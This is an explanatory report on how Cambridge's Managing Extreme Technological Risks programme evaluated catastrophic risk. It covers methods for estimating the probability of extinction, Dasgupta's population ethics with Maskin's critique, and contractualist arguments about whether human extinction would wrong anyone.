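# Evaluating and valuing catastrophic risk in Cambridge's Managing Extreme Technological Risks programme

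## What did the Cambridge strand set out to evaluate, and can such risks be given probabilities?

Managing Extreme Technological Risks was a research programme at the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent collapse of civilisation, and the programme dealt mainly with risks that new technology might create, such as an engineered pandemic or artificial intelligence outside human control. The philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn founded the centre in November 2012, according to *Existential Risk*, a case study the university wrote for a national assessment of research. The Templeton World Charity Foundation funded the programme with a grant of $2,744,668 from October 2015 to September 2018, with Price as director, according to the foundation's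 public record of the grant, *Managing Extreme Technological Risk*. The plan was to start from a rough model of what studying and managing such risks requires, try out parts of it, and correct the model based on what worked and what failed.

Evaluation was one of several sub-projects when the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (2015) advertised new posts that October. The others included studies of whether the culture of science suits the long-term management of extreme risk and how to make innovators aware of risk without discouraging innovation, as well as foresight work to identify threats before they arrived. The evaluation post covered what cost-benefit analysis can and cannot do for extreme risks, how these risks compare with other global priorities, what we owe to future generations, and how to treat a tiny probability of an enormous loss.

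The economist Partha Dasgupta advised the programme. An October 2015 advertisement from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), *Research Associate (Fixed Term)*, placed the evaluation researcher under his direction, with Price as line manager. Simon Beard arrived in April 2016 from a project on population ethics at Oxford. CSER's spring 2015 advertisement, *Postdoctoral researcher*, had asked for a version of cost-benefit analysis better suited to extreme risks. Beard had the more radical aim of establishing alternatives to cost-benefit analysis, according to the staff profile at CRASSH, the Cambridge humanities centre that then housed CSER. Patrick Kaczmarek co-wrote work with Beard, including the evaluation chapter of *Managing Extreme Technological Risk*, the book in which the programme's members looked back on their work.

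### Why the usual method struggles

Cost-benefit analysis is a standard way of deciding whether a project is worth its cost. The analyst lists what could happen with and without the project, puts a sum of money on each outcome (often based on what the people affected would pay to get it or avoid it), multiplies each sum by its probability and adds up the results. This works fairly well for a flood barrier, because rivers have flooded before and the people living beside them can say what protection is worth to them. Human extinction has never happened, so there is no past frequency from which to estimate its probability. Putting a monetary value on preventing it is also hard. *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025) suggests that one possible reason societies have spent so little on global catastrophes is that we do not know what reducing them is worth in the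 terms we normally use to make decisions.

Much of the loss would also fall on people who do not exist yet and, if extinction comes, never will. Nobody can ask them what they would pay to avoid it, and philosophers disagree about whether never living is a loss to anyone. The result also depends heavily on the discount rate the analyst chooses, which sets how much less a benefit counts the later it arrives. At 3% a year, a benefit of $1 million a century from now counts for about $52,000 today. At 1%, it counts for about $370,000, roughly seven times as much. For a benefit two centuries away, the difference is about fiftyfold.

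Population ethics is the study of how to compare outcomes in which different people, or different numbers of people, exist. Wellbeing is how good a life is for the person who lives it, with zero meaning neither good nor bad. Possible people are those whose existence depends on what we choose. How much they count greatly affects the value of reducing extinction risk. Suppose a measure lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million. If only the roughly eight billion people now alive count, the measure saves about 8,000 lives in expectation. If survival would lead to another eight trillion lives (an invented figure) and these count equally, it saves about eight million.

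Total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the largest sum of wellbeing, favours the larger figure, provided the future lives are good ones. But it also implies that a large enough population of lives barely worth living is better than a smaller one of very good lives. Ten billion people at wellbeing 100 make a total of 1,000 billion, while 1,001 billion people at wellbeing 1, whose lives are barely worth living, make a total of 1,001 billion and so rank higher. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this implication the Repugnant Conclusion, and most people find it hard to accept. Anyone who thinks extinction is terrible because of the number of lives it would prevent has to accept it or find another way to value populations. The problem arises for both Dasgupta's population models and Beard and Kaczmarek's arguments about extinction.

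### Where the numbers come from

The evaluation still needs a probability, however one counts people. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2024) reviewed how researchers had arrived at existing estimates in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, first published in December 2019. They collected 67 published claims about 13 kinds of hazard and listed them in an appendix. Thomas Rowe and Beard had laid the groundwork in a working paper, *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments* (2018). The review covered extinction, the collapse of civilisation and the major catastrophes that people commonly associate with either. It excluded a paper whose answer still contained an unknown quantity, and another whose figure was only an illustration. The main text describes no search procedure, so it is hard to judge how complete the collection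 is.

The meaning of a probability is unclear for an event that can happen only once, such as extinction. Frequentists define probability by how often an event occurs over many observations, and there are no observations of extinction. Bayesians treat probability as a degree of belief. They start with a prior, which is a belief held before looking at the evidence, and revise it by Bayes' rule as evidence comes in. Most people who study existential risk take the Bayesian view, which allows them to assign a probability to extinction. But because there is so little evidence, the revisions are small and the result depends heavily on the prior.

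Beard and colleagues sorted the methods into four families and graded each method on four criteria. Rigour is how well the method uses the limited evidence, including whether it can draw on many kinds of expertise and absorb new information. Uncertainty is how well it lets assessors state their confidence and correct their biases. Accessibility is whether a small research group has the time and skill to apply it. Utility is whether the result is credible and helps in choosing policies. The grades are informal judgements from Very Low to High, with an asterisk marking the ones Beard and colleagues were less sure of.

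| Family | Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analytical | Doomsday and similar arguments | Very Low | Very Low | High | Very Low |
| Modelling | Extrapolation and toy models | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Modelling | Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium* | Medium* |
| Modelling | Bayesian networks | High/Medium | High | Low | Medium* |
| Modelling | Adapted large-scale models | High | High | Very Low | High |
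| Subjective | Individual opinion | Low/Medium | Very Low | High | Low |
| Subjective | Opinion surveys | Medium | Low | Medium* | Low |
| Structured | Weighted aggregation | Low/Medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Structured | Enhanced solicitation | High/Medium | Medium* | Low | Medium* |
| Structured | Prediction markets | Medium | Low | Medium* | Low |

Analytical arguments need no evidence about any particular hazard. The best known is the doomsday argument, which treats our place in human history as a random draw. In Richard Gott's 1993 version, there is a 2.5% chance that we live in the last 2.5% of humanity's time. If we do not, humanity's future will last at least one thirty-ninth as long as its past. If that past is 200,000 years, the chance of extinction within about 5,100 years is at most 2.5%. Fergus Simpson also used a doomsday argument, but got a 20% chance of extinction within a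 century. The estimates differ so much because the argument has several versions and depends on assumptions about how many people will ever live and how risk is spread over time. Beard and colleagues would use such arguments only to help choose a prior.

Models start from past events. Where there is a record, as with asteroid impacts or eruptions, researchers can use it to calculate a frequency. Where there is none, a toy model (a deliberately simple one) can break the event into steps that do have a record. Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby did this in 2014 for the risk that gain-of-function research on influenza, which gives the virus new abilities in the laboratory, would cause a pandemic. For that to happen, someone in the laboratory has to catch the virus and biosecurity then has to fail, so the probability of a pandemic is the probability of an infection multiplied by the probability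 that biosecurity fails given an infection. In 2015 the virologist Ron Fouchier applied the same model to the same risk and got a result that differed from theirs by more than seven orders of magnitude, which is the difference between once in a thousand years and once in ten billion years.

Both sides could do the multiplication, but they could not agree on how to interpret the historical data. As Fouchier pointed out, safety standards have generally risen, so an old accident rate may not describe a modern laboratory. On this evidence, I would not put much trust in either figure without a separate argument for its inputs.

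A historical record can also mislead because rare events may be missing from it. Suppose that asteroids of a certain size strike with a true probability of 0.004 a year. There is then about a 67% chance of seeing none in a century, which would give an observed frequency of zero. Gordon Woo proposes counting near misses as well. The very worst events pose a further difficulty, known as the "anthropic shadow". If one had happened, nobody would be here to record it, so its absence from our past provides little evidence about its probability.

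Fault trees and Bayesian networks handle more complicated systems. A fault tree works backwards from a failure, through "and" and "or" gates, to the events that could produce it, then combines their probabilities to give the probability of the failure. A Bayesian network can also represent causes that depend on one another, but the modeller must supply a probability for every such link. When the review appeared, nobody had applied a Bayesian network directly to existential risk. Adapting a large existing model, such as those of climate scientists, scored best on everything except accessibility. But the catastrophic outcomes are outliers in a model built for other purposes, and critics can dismiss them as failures of the model.

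### Asking experts

Of the sources in the review, 45% relied at least partly on opinion, without direct reference to a model, data or analytical argument. These included every source on the threat from AI. Surveys improve on a single opinion if the respondents judge independently, which is doubtful when they are surveyed at the same conference. Multiplying median estimates can also mislead. Suppose three experts put the chance of superintelligence at 90%, 50% and 10%, and the chance that it would then cause extinction at 10%, 50% and 90%, respectively. Multiplying the two medians gives 25%, but the experts' own overall estimates are 9%, 25% and 9%, with a median of 9%.

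Beard and colleagues most wanted to see wider use of "enhanced solicitation", a group of methods that try to improve experts' judgements before combining them. In the Delphi technique, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, a panel answers the same questions over two or more rounds. After each round, a facilitator circulates an anonymous summary of the answers and the reasons for them, those with extreme answers have to justify them, and everyone may revise. The newer IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) lets participants argue directly and does not push them towards consensus.

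In unpublished interviews, David Manheim asked specialists in infectious disease about a natural disease that kills a billion people, and they disputed that this could ever happen. He pointed to other natural events with catastrophic effects, asked for a fundamental reason why disease should be different, and had them work out what properties such a disease would need. Only one still called it impossible, and that expert now had a reason, which was that public health responses would always be enough. Manheim's questioning drew out reasoning that a questionnaire would have missed, though an interviewer who argues with the experts may also influence their answers.

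Researchers can check these methods only to a limited extent. The Good Judgement Project, a large forecasting study, identified "superforecasters" by scoring their predictions against what happened, but their advantage shrank markedly on questions more than twelve months ahead. Nobody can score a forecast of extinction, so the case for structured elicitation rests on its record with other questions and its requirement that people write down their reasons.

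No method came out best overall, so the recommendations depend on the purpose and the resources available. Toy models can stimulate research and supply priors. Adapted large models suit well-resourced groups, and prediction markets suit near misses, because a bet on extinction can never pay out. For AI, the authors wanted structured elicitation instead of loose surveys, and they proposed Delphi or IDEA for any update of the Global Challenges Foundation's report on catastrophic risks. Their sharpest complaint was that researchers kept repeating weak estimates when better ones existed, and left out their reasoning and uncertainty even where including them would have been easy. For example, Robert Decker's estimate for supervolcanic eruptions is widely cited, although it is higher than most others and many volcanologists think it pessimistic.

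### Baum's criticism and the reply

The review dealt with the probability of a hazard and set its severity aside. In a largely friendly reply, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe* (2020), Seth Baum argued that the two are hard to separate. For example, the probability of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war is P₁ × P₂, where P₁ is the probability of the war and P₂ is the probability that the war would cause civilisation to collapse, or worse. With invented figures of 10% and 5%, the product is 0.5%. Most familiar risk-analysis techniques help to estimate P₁. P₂ depends on how well the survivors cope, which requires a different kind of study.

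The probability of a global catastrophe also depends on how one defines it. *Extinction of the human species* cites one definition that sets the threshold at ten million deaths or $10 trillion of damage, and another that sets it at the deaths of a tenth of the world's population, which is now about eighty times as many. Estimates that use such different thresholds are for different events, so a table that lists them side by side can mislead readers into comparing them directly.

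Baum also found, as he writes in his list of *Publications*, that the best methods are the most difficult to implement. The grades mostly support this, although weighted aggregation is both difficult to use and poor in its results. He also doubted that decisions always need a probability. If a precaution is cheap and worth taking on any plausible estimate, a better estimate would not change the decision.

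Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *Existential Risk Assessment*, agreed with most of this. They accepted the trade-off between rigour and accessibility but held that the field could easily improve on both. This view is supported by their review, which cites evidence that one hour of training in probabilistic reasoning noticeably improves forecasts. Few of the people who had published opinions about extinction reported any training. They added that a term like "existential catastrophe" can carry a value judgement as well as a description, and that how good a probability claim needs to be depends on what it is for.

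AI remains the hardest case because analysts cannot list everything that might go wrong. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) suggest that one group should write detailed scenarios of AI catastrophes while insurance underwriters, who price rare disasters for a living, independently estimate the probability and loss for each. These estimates would still be expert judgement, because the underwriters would have no history of such claims.

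## How much does it matter that more people come to exist?

How great a loss extinction would be depends on how much it matters that more people come to exist. Partha Dasgupta, who later advised the programme, published his first article on this question, "On the Concept of Optimum Population", in 1969. His fullest answer is the essay "Birth and Death", which grew out of his 2011 Arrow Lecture at Stanford. It came out as a working paper in 2016 and then as the main part of his book *Time and the Generations* (2019). The essay is not a product of the programme.

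### The Genesis Problem

Dasgupta starts with an imaginary observer outside the world who decides how many people should live in it. He calls this the Genesis Problem. The model has no time in it, and everyone is identical and receives an equal share of what the economy produces. The economist Eric Maskin sets out the problem in a reply printed in the book, *Commentary on Partha Dasgupta's Birth and Death*. The observer chooses N to maximise

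N · U(A·F(K,N)/N)

Here N is the number of people and K is the stock of natural resources. F gives the output that N people can produce from K, and A scales that output. Dividing A·F(K,N) by N gives each person's consumption. U converts consumption into wellbeing, with positive values for good lives and negative values for bad ones. Multiplying each person's wellbeing by N gives total wellbeing, so the observer is a total utilitarian.

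Each extra person adds their own wellbeing to the total but leaves less output for everyone else. How large a population the observer should choose depends on the shape of U. Economists usually assume that U is concave, which means that each extra unit of consumption improves a life by less than the last.

Suppose, in an example constructed for this report, that output is fixed at 100 however many people there are, and that each person's wellbeing is U(c) = (1 − c^(−s))/s, where c is consumption per person. Wellbeing is zero at c = 1, and a larger s makes U curve more sharply. With s = 1, total wellbeing is N − N²/100 for a population of N, which is highest with 50 people who each consume 2. With s = 9, total wellbeing is highest with about 77 people who each consume about 1.29. As s rises further, the consumption level that maximises total wellbeing approaches 1, where life has no value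 for the person living it.

This is because a sharply curved U flattens out soon after the zero level. With s = 9, someone who consumes 1.29 already has nine-tenths of the wellbeing that unlimited consumption could bring, so the observer does more good by using any spare output to support another person. The example also shows that "barely worth living" is ambiguous. These 77 people consume little more than the zero level, but more consumption would hardly improve their lives.

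Maskin doubts the usual reasons for assuming that U is concave. One is that inequality is bad, but that is a view about how to combine different people's wellbeing, and this formula just adds it up. The other is that people dislike risk, but the Genesis Problem involves no uncertainty, and people's attitudes to gambles may not match how well their lives go. Dasgupta's own summary in *Birth and Death* links the low living standard to these same two aversions. If Maskin is right, the shape of U has to come from evidence about how much consumption improves lives. The best population size depends heavily on that shape. If U were the straight line c − 1, total wellbeing in the example would be 100 − N, and the best population would be as small as possible.

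Maskin also questions the assumption that each extra worker adds less to output than the last. A larger population can specialise more, so output per person may rise until natural resources run short. This would not change Dasgupta's results, because resources do eventually run short. But it would make average utilitarianism, which ranks populations by wellbeing per person, a more serious alternative. In Dasgupta's version of the problem, every extra person lowers the average, so average utilitarianism absurdly implies that the best population is zero.

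### How good is a life just above zero?

Dasgupta accepts that the best population for a total utilitarian may have a living standard close to zero, but he denies that this is repugnant. If zero is the point above which life is good for the person living it, all these people have good lives. Dasgupta thinks the Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick misunderstood the zero level, and that this may explain why philosophers have recoiled from the theory.

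Dasgupta objects to the common picture of a life just above zero as one that its owner only slightly prefers to suicide. People in deep misery, he argues, may go on living because of religion, fear of dying or loyalty to their families. He suggests instead imagining the life a child is likely to have and asking whether we should hesitate to create that child. *Does the repugnant conclusion have any probative force?* (Cowie, 2016) quotes a manuscript in which he concludes that the zero level lies above an income of two dollars a day, "possibly a lot higher".

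Christopher Cowie tried the same test and got a different answer. Billions of people have lived on very little, with the usual mixture of good and bad experiences, and he thinks one could reasonably consider it acceptable to create such a life for its own sake. The result depends on which features one has in mind and how one describes them. Cowie therefore thinks we know too little about lives near zero for the Repugnant Conclusion to count for or against total utilitarianism. This also weakens Dasgupta's defence, which depends on the zero level being fairly high.

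Maskin suggests that the observer might think like a parent, who wants children's lives to be very good, not just good. Such a parent would create people only if their wellbeing exceeded some critical level above zero. With s = 1 and a critical level of 0.2, the best population in the example falls from 50 to 40. But this view treats creating someone with wellbeing 0.1 as a loss, even though that person has a good life. Dasgupta rejects the view, and Maskin sees only limited use for it.

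Parfit had suggested a response to the Repugnant Conclusion that he called perfectionism. On this view, the best things in life have a higher kind of value that no quantity of lesser goods can match, so a huge population with only minor pleasures would be worse than a smaller one with great art, love and knowledge. In *Perfectionism and the Repugnant Conclusion* (2019), written for the strand, Beard argues that a life can contain the best things and still be barely worth living if it also contains enough suffering or frustration. A large enough population of such lives would have more of the best things in total than the smaller, happier one, so perfectionism alone does not rule out the Repugnant Conclusion.

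Beard's solution is to add a second claim, for example that bad things do not weigh against many good things on equal terms. The suffering in those lives could then make the larger population worse. One objection is that any such asymmetry leads to what Parfit called the Ridiculous Conclusion because he found it so implausible. Beard answers that perfectionism faces very similar objections, and that they beg the question against both views. This answer defends both views equally well, but it gives someone who finds both implausible no reason to accept either. In *On Theory X and What Matters Most*, Beard and Kaczmarek later made the broader claim that Parfit's work contains all the parts of a satisfactory population ethics.

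### Giving possible people less weight

Dasgupta defends total utilitarianism against the charge of repugnance but does not accept it as a guide for real decisions. People who already exist make the real decisions about population. He models these people on potential parents, who give a possible child less weight than themselves and their existing children but know that they will share equally with the child once it is born. He calls the resulting theory generation-relative utilitarianism.

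Suppose N₀ people exist and are deciding how many more, N₁, to add. They maximise

N₀·U(c) + μ·N₁·U(c)

where c is the consumption that everyone will have after the new people arrive, and μ is the weight on possible people, which is less than 1. The table continues the example with output of 100, s = 1 and 20 existing people.

| Weight μ | People added | Total population | Consumption each | Wellbeing each |
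|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 50 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 40 | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 20 | 5 | 0.8 |

If the 20 people give newcomers' wellbeing a weight of 1, they choose the same total as the outside observer. At a weight of 0.25 they add nobody, because the first newcomer's wellbeing of about 0.8 would count as 0.2, and the existing people would together lose about 0.2 by sharing with one more person.

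Dasgupta argues for the lower weight by comparing parents' decision whether to revive a daughter who lies unconscious, like Sleeping Beauty, with the decision whether to have a child (Harcourt 2020, *Unravelling the 'P' Word in Environment and Development*). Suppose the parents can do only one, and that the daughter would have wellbeing of 50 if she woke and the new child would have 60 (both figures are invented). Under total utilitarianism, they should leave her asleep. Most people would say they should wake her, because she already exists and the new child does not. With μ = 0.5, the new child's wellbeing counts as only 30, so waking the daughter has the higher value.

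The case supports some difference in weight but doesn't show how large it should be. At a weight of 0.5, the parents should still choose the new child if its wellbeing would be above 100. *Repugnance and replacement*, a post on an effective altruism forum, notes that only some versions of Dasgupta's view rule out killing people to make room for others who would be far better off. The parents may also have a special duty to their own daughter, which would explain the intuition without showing that possible people in general count for less.

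Setting μ at zero would be too extreme. If only the wellbeing of present people matters, a future of bliss is no better than a future of misery, as the philosopher Hilary Greaves pointed out in a 2016 talk at CSER, *Extinction risk and population ethics*. Any positive value of μ avoids that result. Zero would, however, fit the common intuition that adding people is neutral in itself, which Broome (1996) tested against three theories in *The Welfare Economics of Population*.

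Maskin tried a more individual version, in which each person gives the weight μ to everyone else, whether they exist yet or not. With μ = 0.25, each of the 20 people in the example would want to add 28 or 29 others, whereas Dasgupta's formula adds none. Dasgupta's theory therefore keeps the population down because it favours existing people over possible ones, and selfishness has little to do with it. Maskin does not recommend replacing Dasgupta's formula with his own.

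A common objection is that the theory is incoherent, because its ranking of two outcomes can change with the point of view. Suppose μ is again 0.25 and the choice is between 20 people at wellbeing 0.8 and 50 people at 0.5. For the original 20, the smaller population scores 16 and the larger one 13.75. Once all 50 exist, they all have full weight, so the larger population scores 25 and the smaller one still scores 16. Dasgupta replies that this is a contradiction only if we try to rank outcomes from no one's point of view, whereas every real decision is made by someone. He had already argued in *Lives and well-being* (1988) that we should not expect a single ethical ordering when we can choose the size of future generations. The reply is consistent, but it means the theory can be used to judge how bad extinction would be only from the standpoint of a particular generation.

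From our own standpoint, the loss could still be enormous. If the eight trillion future people in the earlier example had a weight of 0.25, lowering the chance of extinction by one in a million would be worth about two million lives instead of eight million.

### Many generations

The full model has a limited flow of resources and an indefinite series of generations. Each generation decides how many people will follow it but leaves later decisions to its successors. This leads to a smaller population and a higher living standard than total utilitarianism does. Dasgupta (1997), in *Population, consumption and resources*, reached a similar result with an earlier version of the theory. Each generation also becomes a trustee of the capital it inherits. The weight μ is separate from pure time preference because it depends on whether people already exist, not on when they live.

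Dasgupta treats the outcome as a Nash equilibrium, in which each generation makes its best choice while taking the others' choices as given. Maskin objects that later generations would respond if an earlier one chose differently. In the example with μ = 0.5, a generation of 20 people would add 20 more, but a generation of 30 would add only five. Maskin recommends subgame perfect equilibrium, in which each generation works out how its successors would react to every choice it might make. He also notes that if families decide separately, they will have more children than the generation would choose collectively, because each family ignores part of the burden on everyone else.

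### How many people could the Earth support?

In *How Many People Can Earth Support in Comfort?*, Dasgupta (2024) says humanity uses too much of nature when N·y/α > G(S). N is world population, y is output per person, and α measures how efficiently the economy turns nature's goods into output. S is the stock of the biosphere, and G(S) is how much it can supply sustainably. The largest sustainable population is therefore α·G(S)/y. The inequality comes from an annex to the 2021 Dasgupta Review, a separate study of the economics of biodiversity that the UK government commissioned.

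In an essay reprinted in *Time and the Generations*, Dasgupta and his daughter Aisha Dasgupta used this kind of reasoning to estimate a sustainable population. Cafaro's *What is the optimal human population?* explains the calculation. World output was about $110 trillion a year, and humanity's demands on nature were about 60% above the sustainable level, so sustainable output was roughly $70 trillion. That would support 3.5 billion people at an average income of $20,000, above which surveys in rich countries find little gain in happiness, or seven billion at $10,000.

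These are the largest populations that could be sustained at a chosen income. The theory in "Birth and Death" also has to determine the income, and according to Cafaro, Dasgupta's optimum under that theory ranges from 0.5 to 5 billion people. The range reflects uncertainty about how much the biosphere can provide, how much weight future people should have, and how to balance their number against their consumption. A later version of the joint essay, which measured environmental impact by production instead of consumption, gave 1.8 billion.

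The figure of 3.5 billion is based on the assumption that each dollar of output will do as much damage as it does now. On the same numbers, a 60% rise in efficiency would make the original population and income sustainable. Dasgupta, Dasgupta and Barrett (2021), in *Population, Ecological Footprint and the Sustainable Development Goals*, therefore also ask how fast efficiency would have to rise. The demographer Joel Cohen reviewed 66 estimates of this kind and found that they depend heavily on definitions. He recalls that review in *Can Earth support 4 billion people sustainably and well?* (2024).

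Wendy Harcourt, who studies gender and development, objects to the politics of the question. Dasgupta's model has no countries and no differences between peoples. Harcourt argues that scarcity often comes from who controls land and resources, and that talk of overpopulation tends to place the burden on poor women, especially in Africa, while rich countries do much of the consuming. Dasgupta says he only wants to "get a sense of the numbers involved, nothing more". But the joint essay goes further, arguing that a couple's right to choose their family size should not override the interests of everyone their choice affects.

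Harcourt criticises the step from a global total to a policy, not the mathematics. Dasgupta's own condition gives her criticism some support, because lowering y among the rich reduces the demand on nature just as lowering N does, and the condition does not determine which is fairer.

### Fewer people as protection against extinction

Greaves gave a different argument for a smaller population in her talk at CSER. She observed that many popular arguments for reducing population assume average utilitarianism, because they rest only on the claim that each person would have more if there were fewer people. To favour a smaller population, a total utilitarian needs a reason to think that more people now would mean fewer or worse lives later, and a higher risk of extinction would be the strongest such reason.

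Some invented figures show why. Halving a population of eight billion for 200 years would mean 800 billion fewer years of life. If humanity could otherwise last a million years at eight billion people, the loss from extinction would be about 10,000 times as large. A total utilitarian should therefore accept the smaller population if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than 0.01 percentage points, leaving aside any change in how well people live.

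It is much less clear whether a smaller population would lower the risk. It might be richer per person, which could reduce conflict over resources but also make dangerous technology easier to develop. Greaves put more weight on how fast technology advances relative to the institutions that could keep it safe. More people probably produce new technology faster, roughly in proportion to their number, while institutions may depend more on the passage of time. Suppose eight billion people would take 100 years to develop a dangerous technology, four billion would take 200, and good institutions would take 150 years in either case. The larger population would then face 50 years of danger, while the smaller one would have its institutions ready 50 years before the technology arrived.

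The argument fails if larger populations also improve their institutions faster, or if preventing some dangers, such as asteroids, requires technology. Greaves herself called the argument inconclusive.

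## Who would be wronged if humanity ended?

Suppose the only way to live for a thousand years left us unable to have children, and everyone chose it. Human history would end when these people died. In *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, Parfit (2017) asks whether that would be bad and whether these people would have acted wrongly. Nobody in this case dies early or acts against their will, so if the choice is wrong, the reason is probably not its effect on people who already exist.

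Some people see nothing wrong with this end to history, because they accept what Parfit calls the strong narrow person-affecting principles. On these principles, an outcome cannot be worse, and an act cannot be wrong, if it is worse for no one. People who never exist are not worse off, so ending history this way would be neither bad nor wrong.

Parfit rejects the narrow principles because of cases like that of Clare, an imaginary woman. If Clare conceives a child now, the child will have a disease that kills at forty, after a life well worth living. If she waits two months, she will conceive a different child, who will live to eighty. Conceiving now is not worse for the first child, who would otherwise never have existed, yet most people think Clare should wait. Parfit called this the Non-Identity Problem. It also arises for large policies, such as a cheap energy policy that worsens global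 warming. The policy changes who has children and when, so the people who suffer from it centuries later would not have existed without it.

His solution is that people benefit from coming into existence if their lives are worth living, which he calls an existential benefit. On his Wide Principle, one outcome is in one way worse than another if it benefits people less, even if the two outcomes contain different people. Clare's first child benefits from existing, but less than the second child would have.

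The same reasoning applies to the thousand-year lives. Suppose eight billion people each gain 920 years, or about 7.4 trillion extra years of life in total. If humanity instead continued at eight billion for a million years, people would live 8,000 trillion years in total, about a thousand times as many. These figures are invented, but Parfit thought the difference would be very large.

The Wide Principle ranks outcomes but does not settle whether an act is wrong, a question Parfit said he would return to. He submitted the unfinished draft on 1 January 2017 and died early the next morning. Beard and Kaczmarek addressed the question in two papers.

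### Why a contractualist may find no victim

The obstacle is what Parfit called the No Complainants Claim, that an act is wrong only if it wrongs someone who does, did or will exist. This claim is less strict than the narrow principles, because an act can wrong people without making them worse off. Parfit thought some of the clearest examples involve people who are already dead.

The claim fits well with contractualism, T. M. Scanlon's view that an act is wrong if principles no one could reasonably reject would forbid it. *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction* (Beard and Kaczmarek, 2019) sets out two restrictions Scanlon places on the reasons for rejecting a principle. The impersonalist restriction excludes values that are not values for anyone in particular, and the individualist restriction allows only the reasons that individuals have for objecting. A total utilitarian's sum of wellbeing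 is therefore not the kind of reason that can justify rejecting a principle.

The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns applied this view to extinction in 2017. She considered four reasons why extinction might be wrong: it would prevent many people from existing, end rational life and civilisation, bring pain or death to existing people, and cause them psychological trauma. She argued that a contractualist can accept only the last two. If we follow a principle that lets us not create someone, that person never exists and so bears no burden. She also argued that existence is a precondition for having interests, rather than an interest itself. On her view, a war that kills everyone would still be wrong, but there is little reason to object to Parfit's thousand-year lives.

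Johann Frick, also a contractualist, agreed about the lost lives in *On the survival of humanity* (2017). He defended the intuition of neutrality, the idea that adding a person to the world makes it neither better nor worse. He still held that we have reason to sustain humanity, because humanity has "final value", meaning it is valuable for its own sake.

### Can failing to create someone wrong them?

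Beard and Kaczmarek broadly accept these positive explanations of why extinction is wrong, but they dispute the claim that contractualists must ignore the people who would never live.

One way to count people who never exist among those wronged is to treat non-existence as equivalent to a life with zero wellbeing, so that never existing is worse for someone than a good life. Beard and Kaczmarek reject this because it would give everyone who never exists the same complaint as someone we had forced down to a neutral life. Since almost any principle affects who will exist, someone could then reject almost every principle, and ethics could offer little guidance on how to act.

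They rely instead on Parfit's idea of existential benefits, and their argument has three steps. The first is that existence can be good for a person without being better for that person than non-existence. Parfit argues that if we caused someone called Sam to exist and suffer for fifty years, that would be bad for Sam, even though Sam would not otherwise have existed to be better off. He concludes that if existence can be bad for someone in this way, it can also be good for someone.

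Next, people have an interest in receiving benefits as well as in avoiding burdens. When a choice affects only people who will exist anyway, failing to benefit them is nearly the same as burdening them, so contractualists have rarely needed to distinguish the two. Beard and Kaczmarek see no reason why only burdens should justify a complaint. Possible future people would be glad to exist, and we ignore their interests if we choose an outcome in which they never do.

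Finally, they suggest that possible people's complaints may weigh less than those of existing people, because the benefit at stake is of a different kind. This is meant to answer another of Finneron-Burns's objections, that if possible people could complain about not being created, nearly everything we do would be wrong. Dasgupta also gives possible people less weight, but for other reasons.

The second step is doubtful. Parfit says that people we create would have reasons to be grateful, but this does not imply that anyone has a complaint if we do not create them. If humanity ends, the supposed complainants never exist, and the No Complainants Claim requires a complainant who has existed, exists or will exist. Beard and Kaczmarek have shown how a contractualist could give up that claim, but not that extinction breaches it.

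The lower weight given to possible people's claims also has to be very low. Suppose a possible child's life would be worth 80 to the child, and having the child would make an unwilling parent worse off by 5. The parent's claim is stronger only if the child's claim has a weight below one-sixteenth. And if a contractualist considers complaints one at a time, eight trillion possible people have no stronger objection than one. The size of the future, which makes extinction so bad for a total utilitarian, would then add nothing to the wrongness of extinction. Beard and Kaczmarek reply that contractualists have trouble weighing claims in many other cases too, and that it would be ad hoc to exclude possible people for this reason alone.

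### Frick's case for neutrality

Beard and Kaczmarek also examine three reasons that Frick gives for the intuition of neutrality. One is that it fits the "procreation asymmetry", the common belief that we have a strong reason not to create someone whose life would be miserable, but no reason to create someone just because their life would be happy. Beard and Kaczmarek answer that neutrality does not always imply the asymmetry, since on many versions of neutrality adding a person is good if the life is good enough, though Frick prefers versions without such a threshold. They also suspect that the asymmetry partly reflects the freedom of prospective parents to decide for themselves.

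John Broome gives another reason. Making a road safer saves lives, and the people saved will have descendants whose combined wellbeing may be much greater than their own, yet nobody counts these descendants when valuing road safety. Beard and Kaczmarek point out that we ignore the descendants with bad lives as well as those with good ones, whereas neutrality applies only to the good lives. If 990 descendants had good lives and ten had bad ones, a strict believer in neutrality would count only the ten, and might conclude that the safer road had made things worse.

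They think we ignore descendants because we know so little about how their lives will go. When we do know, as with genetic research that would spare future people a disability, we count the effect. The second part of this answer is weaker than the first, because someone who is neutral about adding people can still care how well off the people who come to exist will be. The genetic research is therefore not a clear counterexample to that neutrality.

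Frick's remaining reason is that neutrality helps to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. Beard and Kaczmarek reply that every theory of population ethics has some objectionable implication, and that giving future lives value does not determine how to weigh that value. Under Parfit's Wide Dual Person-Affecting Principle, for example, an outcome is better in one way if it benefits people more in total, and better in another way if it benefits each person more. A population of 1,001 billion people at wellbeing 1 is therefore better in the first way than ten billion people at wellbeing 100, but worse in the second. Parfit did not think this principle alone was enough to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion.

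Beard and Kaczmarek admit that none of their arguments would force an unwilling contractualist to change position. They accept that denying possible people any claim is a legitimate view, and argue only that it is one of several a contractualist may hold.

### Sacrifices for posterity

In *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past* (2020), Kaczmarek and Beard grant the No Complainants Claim but argue that extinction would wrong past people who gave up "life, limb and livelihood" for the good of posterity. Even if everyone alive agreed to end humanity, doing so would make these sacrifices less worthwhile.

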